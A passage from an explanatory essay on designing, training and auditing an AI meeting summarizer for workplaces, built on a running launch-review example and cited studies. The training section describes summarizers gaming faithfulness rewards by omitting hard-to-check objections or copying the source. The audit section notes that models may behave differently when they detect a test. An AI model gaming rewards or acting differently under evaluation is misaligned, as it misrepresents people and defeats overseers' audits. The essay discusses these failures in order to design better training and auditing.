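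| The host's choices | The host may change the length, layout and language, and may add readers before the meeting starts. | Software |
| Forbidden orders | Nobody may delete a recorded objection, reword another person's statement, hide an edit, or collect a colleague's remarks from past meetings for an appraisal. | Software |
| Disputes | Show both versions under the names of the people who hold them. Keep the summary and the relevant part of the transcript until the dispute is over. | Software |
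| Notice | Tell people as they join that the summarizer is on, who will read the summary, what it leaves out, what the exceptions are, and how to pause or correct it. | Software |
| Changes | Announce any change to these rules in advance, and never apply it to earlier meetings. | Employer |

If everything worked, Ruth would receive something like this:

> Priya set a new launch date. Lena said a test had failed, and Priya assigned the fix to Tom. Tom said he had warned in March that the old date was unrealistic and that Priya had overruled him. Summaries leave out personal matters.

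The rule on content exists because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead Ruth. Its weakness is the phrase "reasonable reader", since the model has to guess what that reader would care about. Tom's account affects how much Ruth should trust the next estimate and takes only one sentence to include, though Priya could fairly complain that an old argument has no bearing on the new date.

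The rule on confidences protects people from a disclosure that nobody can undo. Priya has a good objection that she may plan a launch around someone who won't be there, and the company could lose money. The rule partly addresses this by forbidding the summary to call the date firm. A hint about unconfirmed staffing could still lead Ruth to guess the reason, so Omar should see the wording first. Mentioning the safety officer may also make people more guarded, but it would be worse to promise secrecy and then break the promise when someone said the product could catch fire.

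Sending the draft to participants first gives Tom and Lena time to correct it before a director reads it, but it also gives Priya time to pressure them. A junior analyst might agree to "clarify" her remark after a private word with her manager. Sending the summary to everyone at once would prevent this, but then Ruth would read any mistakes before anyone could fix them. The ban on deleting objections reduces the risk from the delay, and the "unchecked" label is for decisions that can't wait a day.

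The host needs some control because she knows what the meeting was for, and a five-line summary may be more useful than two pages. But a very short summary could leave Lena out, so the rule on content has to apply at every length, and the software should cut background before it cuts a failed test. Priya may add readers only before the meeting, so that people know their audience when they speak. This will sometimes be a nuisance. If the legal department needs the summary a week later, for example, she could ask the participants to agree or write a note of her own.

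Nobody may delete a recorded objection, not even the person who raised it. Otherwise Priya could ask Tom to delete his. Tom could add that he now thinks he was wrong, and the summary would show both statements, so the rule is less hard than it seems on someone who honestly changes his mind. He could also take back a remark during the meeting, before anyone had relied on it. The rule doesn't apply to private information that the software included by mistake. Omar could have that information removed without leaving a visible mark beside his name.

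The ban on collecting a colleague's remarks stops Priya from using the summarizer to search a year of meetings for evidence that Tom is difficult, though she could still rely on her memory or her own notes. An employer could object that it sometimes has to search, such as when an employee reports harassment. It could allow HR to run a search for a specific complaint and keep a log, which the person whose remarks were searched could see afterwards unless this would endanger someone.

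The summary shows both versions of a disputed event because the software can't find out what happened in March. If Priya disagreed with Tom's account, the summary could add, "Priya said that she had considered Tom's warning and had good reasons for keeping the date." This treats them equally in the summary, but it may make whoever is wrong seem more credible, and a stubborn participant could dispute every line. Limiting each person to one or two sentences would help with the second problem. When the disagreement is about what someone said on the call, the software should quote the transcript, because showing two versions of a recorded sentence would create unnecessary doubt. If possible, someone should check the transcript against the audio first.

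The notice gives people a chance to decide what to say. Most people ignore notices, and Omar evidently missed or forgot the one on the launch call. A short spoken announcement as each person joins would be harder to miss, though it would irritate people who have many meetings a day. The line about personal matters appears on every summary so that it doesn't hint at Omar's secret.

The final rule requires advance notice of changes because the employer writes all the other rules. If the product failed after launch, a company worried about a lawsuit might stop including failed tests in summaries and regenerate the old ones without them. Advance notice makes such a change visible but doesn't prevent it, so the rule is weak wherever staff have no works council or other body that can refuse the change.

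The model's own rules can change too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, before the larger revision in October. If an employer relies on a default, the next version could handle Priya's request differently even though no one at the company changed a setting. It is safer to write down the important rules, even when the current model already follows them.

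## Training the summarizer and auditing its output

A rule telling the summarizer to keep Tom's account of March helps only if the model follows it. How well the model follows it depends partly on its training, which the vendor or the model's developer controls. An employer usually can't change the training, but it can test the summaries.

### One score for everybody

Companies commonly train language models on people's ratings. A rater reads two summaries of the same meeting and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give any summary a score. Further training then adjusts the summarizer so that its summaries score higher. The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks summary *a* over summary *b* is

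P(a over b) = e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the score. Each summary has one score, whoever reads it. Yang and colleagues point out that training data also normally put every instruction under a single "user" role, so the model gets no explicit way to represent Priya and Tom as separate people with separate goals.

The result therefore depends on who rates the summaries. Suppose a summary of the launch review wrongly stated that Tom had proposed the old date himself. Ruth, who missed the call, might find the sentence clear and useful. Tom would rate it lower, but if only recipients rate summaries, the people who are misrepresented can't affect the score.

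A vendor could easily end up relying on ratings from people who open a summary and click a thumbs-up, since those are the easiest to collect. Similarly, if only the host can edit the summary, a model trained on the edits would learn the host's preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when raters differ in ways the reward model's data doesn't record. In its hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot is trained mostly on feedback from high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

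The same thing could happen to the launch summary. Suppose ten people compare Draft A, the short version without Tom's account or the failed test, with Draft C, which includes both. Eight are readers who weren't in the meeting and slightly prefer Draft A. The other two are speakers whose points Draft A leaves out. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| | Draft A | Draft C |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 8 readers | 7 | 6 |
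| Each of the 2 speakers | 2 | 9 |
| Average score | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Share of raters who pick it | 80% | 20% |

Draft C has the higher average, but the reward model receives only the choices. Under the formula above, an 80% share of the choices gives Draft A a lead of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, so training would push the summarizer toward drafts like A. More choices from the same mix of people wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from choices alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater cares. Asking for scores would provide that information but give more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

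Raters can also manipulate the result when they simply choose between drafts. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training ranks options by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an option to each of the others. Suppose there are now six readers and four speakers, and Draft D adds ten minutes of small talk to Draft C. The readers rank the drafts A, C, D and the speakers rank them C, D, A. Draft C beats A with 40% of raters and D with 100%, for an average of 70%. Draft A gets 60% against each, so C wins. If the readers pretended to prefer D to C, C's average would fall to 40% and A, the readers' first choice, would win.

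Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a range of scores instead of a single score. They tried it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained on each kind of rating separately, but only 53% when they mixed the two. They could tell from the drop that the raters were applying different standards.

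The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of the range, which penalizes answers that raters might disagree about. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this reduced how often one version of the model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, without making it less accurate at judging helpfulness. For meeting summaries, a vendor could take a wide range as a sign that readers and speakers disagree about Draft A. But the range would not show that disagreement if only readers had rated the draft.

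### Ratings from each role

A more direct solution is to collect ratings from hosts, speakers and absent readers, train a reward model for each role, and combine the scores using a published rule. If readers and speakers count equally in the example, Draft A scores (7 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5 and Draft C scores (6 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.5. The weights would no longer depend on whom the vendor recruited as raters, though the vendor would still have to defend them.

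Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built something close to this for political questions. People in small groups wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each one, given that member's own opinion. The system then combined the predictions by a formula with an adjustable setting, α:

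W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement and n is the number of people. When α is 0, the formula gives the plain average. As α grows, it approaches maximin, which depends only on the least satisfied member.

When the system used the plain average, participants preferred its statements to those of prompt-only models in more than 70% of comparisons. It produced a statement everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of the rounds where the group started out divided.

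Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some members' opinions out of the process. Those members agreed with the statements less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but their ratings of the statements' quality showed no clear difference. A vendor that asked people only whether a summary was well written could therefore miss that the summary had left them out. Whether statements were chosen by the average rating or by the least satisfied member's rating made no reliable difference. Including Tom and Lena among the raters may matter more than the formula used to combine the ratings.

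However, a summary serves a different purpose from a consensus statement. "The team agreed a new date" might be the only sentence that nobody on the launch call would object to, but it would leave out what Ruth needs to know. Bakker and colleagues note that their model was not specifically trained for factual accuracy. A vendor using this method should apply it only to drafts that have already passed tests for accuracy and material omissions.

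*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that preserves disagreement by producing a list of statements, each representing a different part of the group. A language model writes a statement that many people would support, the method assigns some of those people to it, and the process repeats with everyone who remains. For a list of k statements and a group of n people, the method guarantees that among any n/k people who share a view, at least one gets a statement they like as much as the one they could have agreed on together.

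Fish and colleagues used this method to turn 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy into five statements. Of 100 people in a second sample, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method of its kind with a provable guarantee of representation. The proof assumes that the language model predicts people's views perfectly. In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to Fish and colleagues' paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit.

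With a word limit, the guarantee protects Tom in a small meeting but not in a large one. His account of March takes 18 words: "Tom said he had warned in March that the date was unrealistic and that Priya had overruled him." In a 100-word summary of a call with four people, each person has a claim to 25 words, so Tom can get the sentence in by himself. With ten people, each has a claim to ten words, so he would need one other person's support, even though his warning would be just as relevant to the new date. The number of people who mention a failed test is also a poor guide to whether it belongs in the summary, because a failed test isn't an opinion.

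Vendors can also train for balance over many summaries. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) train models to cover different groups' documents evenly, both within each summary and across a collection of summaries. They create better and worse examples by altering the set of documents, then adjust how much each example counts in training. Balance across a collection would suit people like Lena, who may make only one point in a meeting.

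### Scoring well by leaving things out

With small checking models, it now takes little compute to reward a summarizer for faithfulness, the share of its claims that the transcript supports. But the summarizer can raise that share by leaving out any claim the checker might reject.

Suppose a draft of the launch summary has six claims, and the checker will certainly accept five. The sixth is that Tom said Priya had overruled him. The transcript supports it, but the checker sometimes confuses what Tom said with what happened in March, so it accepts the claim only 70% of the time. If the score is the share of claims accepted, the expected score is (5 + 0.7) ÷ 6 = 0.95 with the sixth claim and 1 without it. Training would therefore teach the model to drop Tom's account even if nothing in the data was biased against him. Disputed points are especially likely to be dropped this way because they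 tend to be harder to check than dates and tasks.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw a similar shortcut when they trained models to give long factual answers. Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers much shorter and less detailed. Their solution was a reward with three parts:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

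T is the number of claims, F is the number the checker accepts, and λ and μ are weights. The middle term rewards detail. Without the last term, including Tom's account in the launch example gives an expected reward of 0.814 + 1.900λ, and dropping it gives 0.833 + 1.792λ, so including it gives the higher expected reward if λ is above about 0.18. On six tests of long answers, Chen and colleagues cut the rate of false claims by an average of 23 percentage points while increasing detail by 23%.

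A reward for detail still doesn't control which details the model includes. The summarizer could replace Tom's account with "the call lasted 40 minutes" without losing points on the first two parts of the reward. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They added the third part of the reward to discourage this, but a summary that omits Tom's account can still beat a reference that omits it too. For meetings, a reward should score objections separately, so that other facts can't make up for a missing objection.

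*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* is more reassuring about omissions. In it, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on pairs of better and worse summaries, which a larger model had scored. The original texts came from seven sources, including public meetings. The table shows results from training for one quality at a time and for all three together. Completeness measures how many of the key facts a summary covers, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that match a key fact.

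| Trained for | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| All three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training for faithfulness barely reduced completeness, while training for conciseness reduced it by 15%. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues used a fixed set of existing summaries, which gave the model less chance to learn new shortcuts. Training a product to write very short notes may therefore cause more omissions than training it to be accurate. But completeness was measured against key facts from reference summaries, and the scores are averages. If the references left out objections, a model could drop every one without lowering its completeness score.

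Copying is another shortcut. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models satisfy faithfulness rewards by copying from the source, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere. If Priya ended the call with "so we're all agreed", a summarizer could copy her words and pass the check, even though Tom and Lena had agreed to nothing.

In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also trained models on conversations with several speakers. Part of the reward came from a scoring guide that gives 40% of its marks for key information, 30% for correctly inferring attitudes and motives, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness. Going by the published weights, 64% of the total reward depends on similarity to a reference summary in wording, meaning and length, and only about 7% depends directly on faithfulness. The method still improved faithfulness on a set of informal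 English chats.

Those weights would be a poor choice for the launch review. Rewarding guesses about attitudes could lead the model to write "Tom was frustrated with Priya", which might come up in his performance review. For workplace records, it would be safer to reward the model for reporting what people said and leaving out their feelings.

### Training a model to keep a confidence

Privacy training has the same problem with omissions. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people judge messages that AI agents wrote on a user's behalf. The raters marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and which of two messages they preferred. The researchers used these judgments to train small models in two ways. The first used a reward model trained on the preferences and the leak labels but not on the omission labels, which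 were rarer. The second used a model as a judge, which was given the human ratings and explanations for each task before it scored a new message.

The table shows the results for one small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. It also includes an older method, CI-RL, that looks for listed words or phrases in the message.

| Training | Leaked | Omitted | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
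| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model without omission labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with the human ratings | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The reward model without omission labels cut leaks by half but made omissions more common. The judge with the human ratings cut leaks almost as much without making omissions more common. Even so, the trained model did worse than GPT-5.5, which avoided both failures 63% of the time with no extra training. An employer that wants to protect Omar might therefore gain more from using a stronger model than from training a small one.

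Tamber and colleagues' raters also didn't see the full records behind the two messages, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message included the missing fact. If two drafts of the launch summary both left out the failed test, a rater without the transcript probably wouldn't mark either one down.

Another approach subtracts a penalty for leaks from a score for usefulness. *Loyal Agents* (2026) does this with a default penalty weight of 0.5. A fully useful message that disclosed everything would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a vague message that leaked nothing and had a usefulness of 0.33 would score 0.33. At that weight, training could favor telling Ruth about Omar's leave over sending her a vague summary. A large enough penalty would reverse that, but it would also reward saying less. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports better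 results from a reward based on the norms of each setting. Training on about 700 artificial examples substantially reduced improper disclosures while preserving usefulness.

Penalizing explicit mentions of a secret doesn't stop hints. He, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indistinguishable Agents*, using pairs of simulated tasks that differed only in a user's private details. A second model read what a shopping agent had done and guessed which version of the user the agent was working for. It guessed right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one case, the user had mentioned a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

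When He and colleagues trained the agent not to mention private facts, explicit mentions almost disappeared within 16 steps, but the second model could still tell the versions apart until the agent stopped answering the store's questions. They then trained the agent on both versions at once and penalized it whenever its behavior revealed which one was real. In tasks that required talking to the store, the agent's success rate rose from 59% to 84%, and the second model did little better than chance.

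A vendor could create two otherwise identical versions of the launch call, one in which Omar mentions medical leave and one in which he talks about a new bicycle. Neither summary should give Priya any hint of which version it came from. A study by He and colleagues found few such hints when an agent only had to send one message, which is closer to what a summarizer does. But small hints can add up if Priya reads a summary every week.

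Of these methods, only Song and colleagues' training used meetings, and those were public. The others used political opinions, reviews, chats, factual questions or simulated tasks. None of this work shows that a vendor can train a summarizer to treat Tom, Lena and Omar fairly in a private workplace meeting, so an employer has good reason to test the finished product.

### Swapping the job titles

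An audit can start with a matched-pair test, which compares outputs for two inputs that differ in only one feature. The auditor marks one important point in each of 200 transcripts, then makes a copy of each transcript in which two speakers swap job titles, so that the marked point comes from a director in one version and a junior analyst in the other. The auditor runs both versions through the same product and checks whether the point appears in each summary. Swapping names instead can test for differences by gender or ethnicity.

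A test result is a better marked point than a statement like "I have approved the budget," because its relevance doesn't depend on the speaker's rank. A summarizer could reasonably treat the director's and analyst's versions of the budget statement differently, since an analyst's approval has no effect.

Suppose the point survives only under the senior title in 30 pairs and only under the junior title in 14. In the other 156 pairs, the title makes no difference. McNemar's test, a standard method for matched pairs, uses only the pairs that differ:

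(30 − 14)² ÷ (30 + 14) = 256 ÷ 44 = 5.82

If titles had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016). Language models can give different answers to the same input, so some pairs would differ even without bias. But those differences should fall about equally on both sides.

The senior title raised the survival rate by eight percentage points (a net 16 of 200 pairs), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 14.4 points. A smaller audit could easily miss an effect this size. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the counts would be 15 and 7, giving a statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of about 0.09.

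An auditor who tests many features will sometimes find a difference by chance. If the audit covered five features, such as title, gender, accent, age and department, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 for each. The result above would no longer meet the threshold. The auditor should therefore decide before the audit which comparison matters most, and publish the results for all of them.

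### Planting a confidence and an objection

Next, the auditor plants confidences like Omar's in transcripts that also contain facts the reader needs. The transcripts should include explicit requests for secrecy, as in ConfAIde's test meetings, and implicitly private remarks, such as Lena mentioning her father's hospital stay. A search for the exact words would miss hints, so someone also has to read the summaries or try to guess the secret from them. The auditor should count missing facts as well as leaks, because a product could pass a test for leaks alone by writing almost nothing. Fu and colleagues found that more useful workplace agents often disclosed more.

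An audit that finds no leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent trials and finds none. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a company where people share something in confidence in 1,000 meetings a month would have about ten leaks a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a leak. The trials also have to be independent. Summarizing one transcript 300 times only shows how the product handles that transcript.

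The auditor can test whether the summarizer keeps dissent by adding one relevant objection to each of 100 transcripts. If 80 of the objections appear in the summaries, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. That rate alone doesn't show whether the summarizer avoids conflict or just drops a lot of remarks, so the auditor can also compare copies of each transcript that differ in one remark. For example, Tom could call the date unrealistic in one copy and realistic in the other. If his support appears much more often than his objection, the summarizer is making the meeting look more harmonious than it was. A third copy in which Lena repeats the objection would show whether a point needs a second supporter to be included.

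### Changing who asks

The auditor then keeps the transcript fixed and changes who requests the summary. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* gives a prompt for personalized summaries that includes a description of the reader, so the auditor could enter descriptions of Priya, Tom and Ruth in turn, changing nothing else. Personal notes may differ, but the official record should include the failed test and Tom's account whoever requests it.

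Some test requests should put increasing pressure on the summarizer. Priya might ask it to keep the summary positive, then ask it to leave out the argument about March, and finally tell it that Ruth has approved the change. A product could pass the first test but fail the third. The auditor should make these requests from ordinary employee accounts, because an administrator's account may have different permissions.

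### Real meetings

Artificial transcripts can't reproduce everything that happens on a call, including interruptions, bad microphones and jokes that only the team understands. The last part of the audit therefore compares a sample of real summaries with the recordings. Everyone recorded should consent, not just the host, and people should be able to refuse without their manager finding out.

Asking for consent makes the audit sample less representative. Teams that get along will probably agree more often than teams that are afraid of their manager, and the fearful teams may have the worst summaries. The auditor can limit this bias by choosing meetings at random before asking for consent, and by reporting how many people refused in each department.

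The auditor should privately ask each person what they thought mattered in the meeting before showing them the summary, because reading it may shape their memory. Each person can then mark what is wrong, what is missing and what should have stayed private. Ruth's rating helps show whether the summary is clear, but Tom should judge whether it represents him accurately.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A tidy transcript in which somebody reveals a secret early on looks like a test, especially if the speakers have names such as "User A". The auditor can make detection harder by planting remarks in real transcripts, with everyone's consent, and running them through the normal product. If the summarizer keeps 95% of planted objections but only 70% of similar objections in real meetings, the employer should trust the lower figure, because either the planted tests are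 too easy or the model is treating them differently.

### Corrections and disputes

No audit can check every summary, so participants need to be able to find and correct errors themselves. Tom should be able to see each sentence about him, the part of the transcript behind it, who received the summary and who edited it. He shouldn't need a license that only managers have. Tom also shouldn't see what Omar said before Tom joined, so the right to inspect can't include the whole transcript for everyone.

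When the recording shows that the summary got someone's words wrong, the employer should correct the text and send the new version to everyone who received the old one. When people disagree about earlier events, such as what happened in March, the summary should show both accounts. Someone outside Priya and Tom's reporting line should decide whether a disagreement is about the summary's accuracy or about earlier events, because Priya could otherwise call Tom's objection an error and remove it.

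The employer should also keep a log of disputes. An entry could contain the original sentence, the requested change, the relevant part of the transcript, the decision and the reason for it. Requests to remove private information need a separate log with restricted access, so that the entries don't reveal that information.

Over time, the log becomes evidence about the product and the people who run it. Suppose managers requested 40 corrections in a year and got 36, while junior staff requested 10 and got 5. The managers may have had better cases, but the difference would justify reading the rejected requests. Junior staff may also request few corrections even when their summaries are inaccurate, since some people would rather accept an error than challenge their manager. The employer should check who requested the corrections before letting the vendor train on them, because the model would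 otherwise learn mostly from managers.

### Who hires the auditor

The vendor has the best access to the model and can run thousands of tests cheaply, but it wants to sell the product. The employer knows its own meetings and has an interest in accurate records. An outside auditor is more independent of both, though whoever pays for the audit usually decides what it covers.

An audit commissioned by the employer may miss harms to staff even if the auditor is honest. The employer might ask whether summaries reach outsiders, whether the action items are accurate and whether the company could face a lawsuit. A product could do well on all three while helping Priya collect Tom's objections for a performance review, and the audit would miss this because nobody asked about it. Staff may also tell an auditor less if they think their answers will reach their manager.

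An employer can protect the recordings without deciding alone what the auditor looks for. Employers do have a reasonable argument for controlling the audit. They are responsible for the recordings, and an outsider with access to hundreds of private meetings is a privacy risk. Staff representatives could also choose tests that support their side in an unrelated dispute.

A better arrangement would let staff representatives or a works council approve the auditor and choose some of the tests. The auditor would give both sides the same report, which would include the number of failures but omit interviewees' names. The contract should prevent the employer from ending the audit early because it dislikes the results. In a workplace with no staff body, employees could elect two or three people to do this, although Lena might hesitate to volunteer if Priya would know.

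The employer should repeat the main tests whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions. Keeping some test transcripts secret from the vendor would make it harder to train the product to pass the tests. The auditor also needs a way to report a serious failure immediately. If the summarizer is sending medical information to managers, Omar shouldn't have to wait for the annual report before someone turns that feature off.
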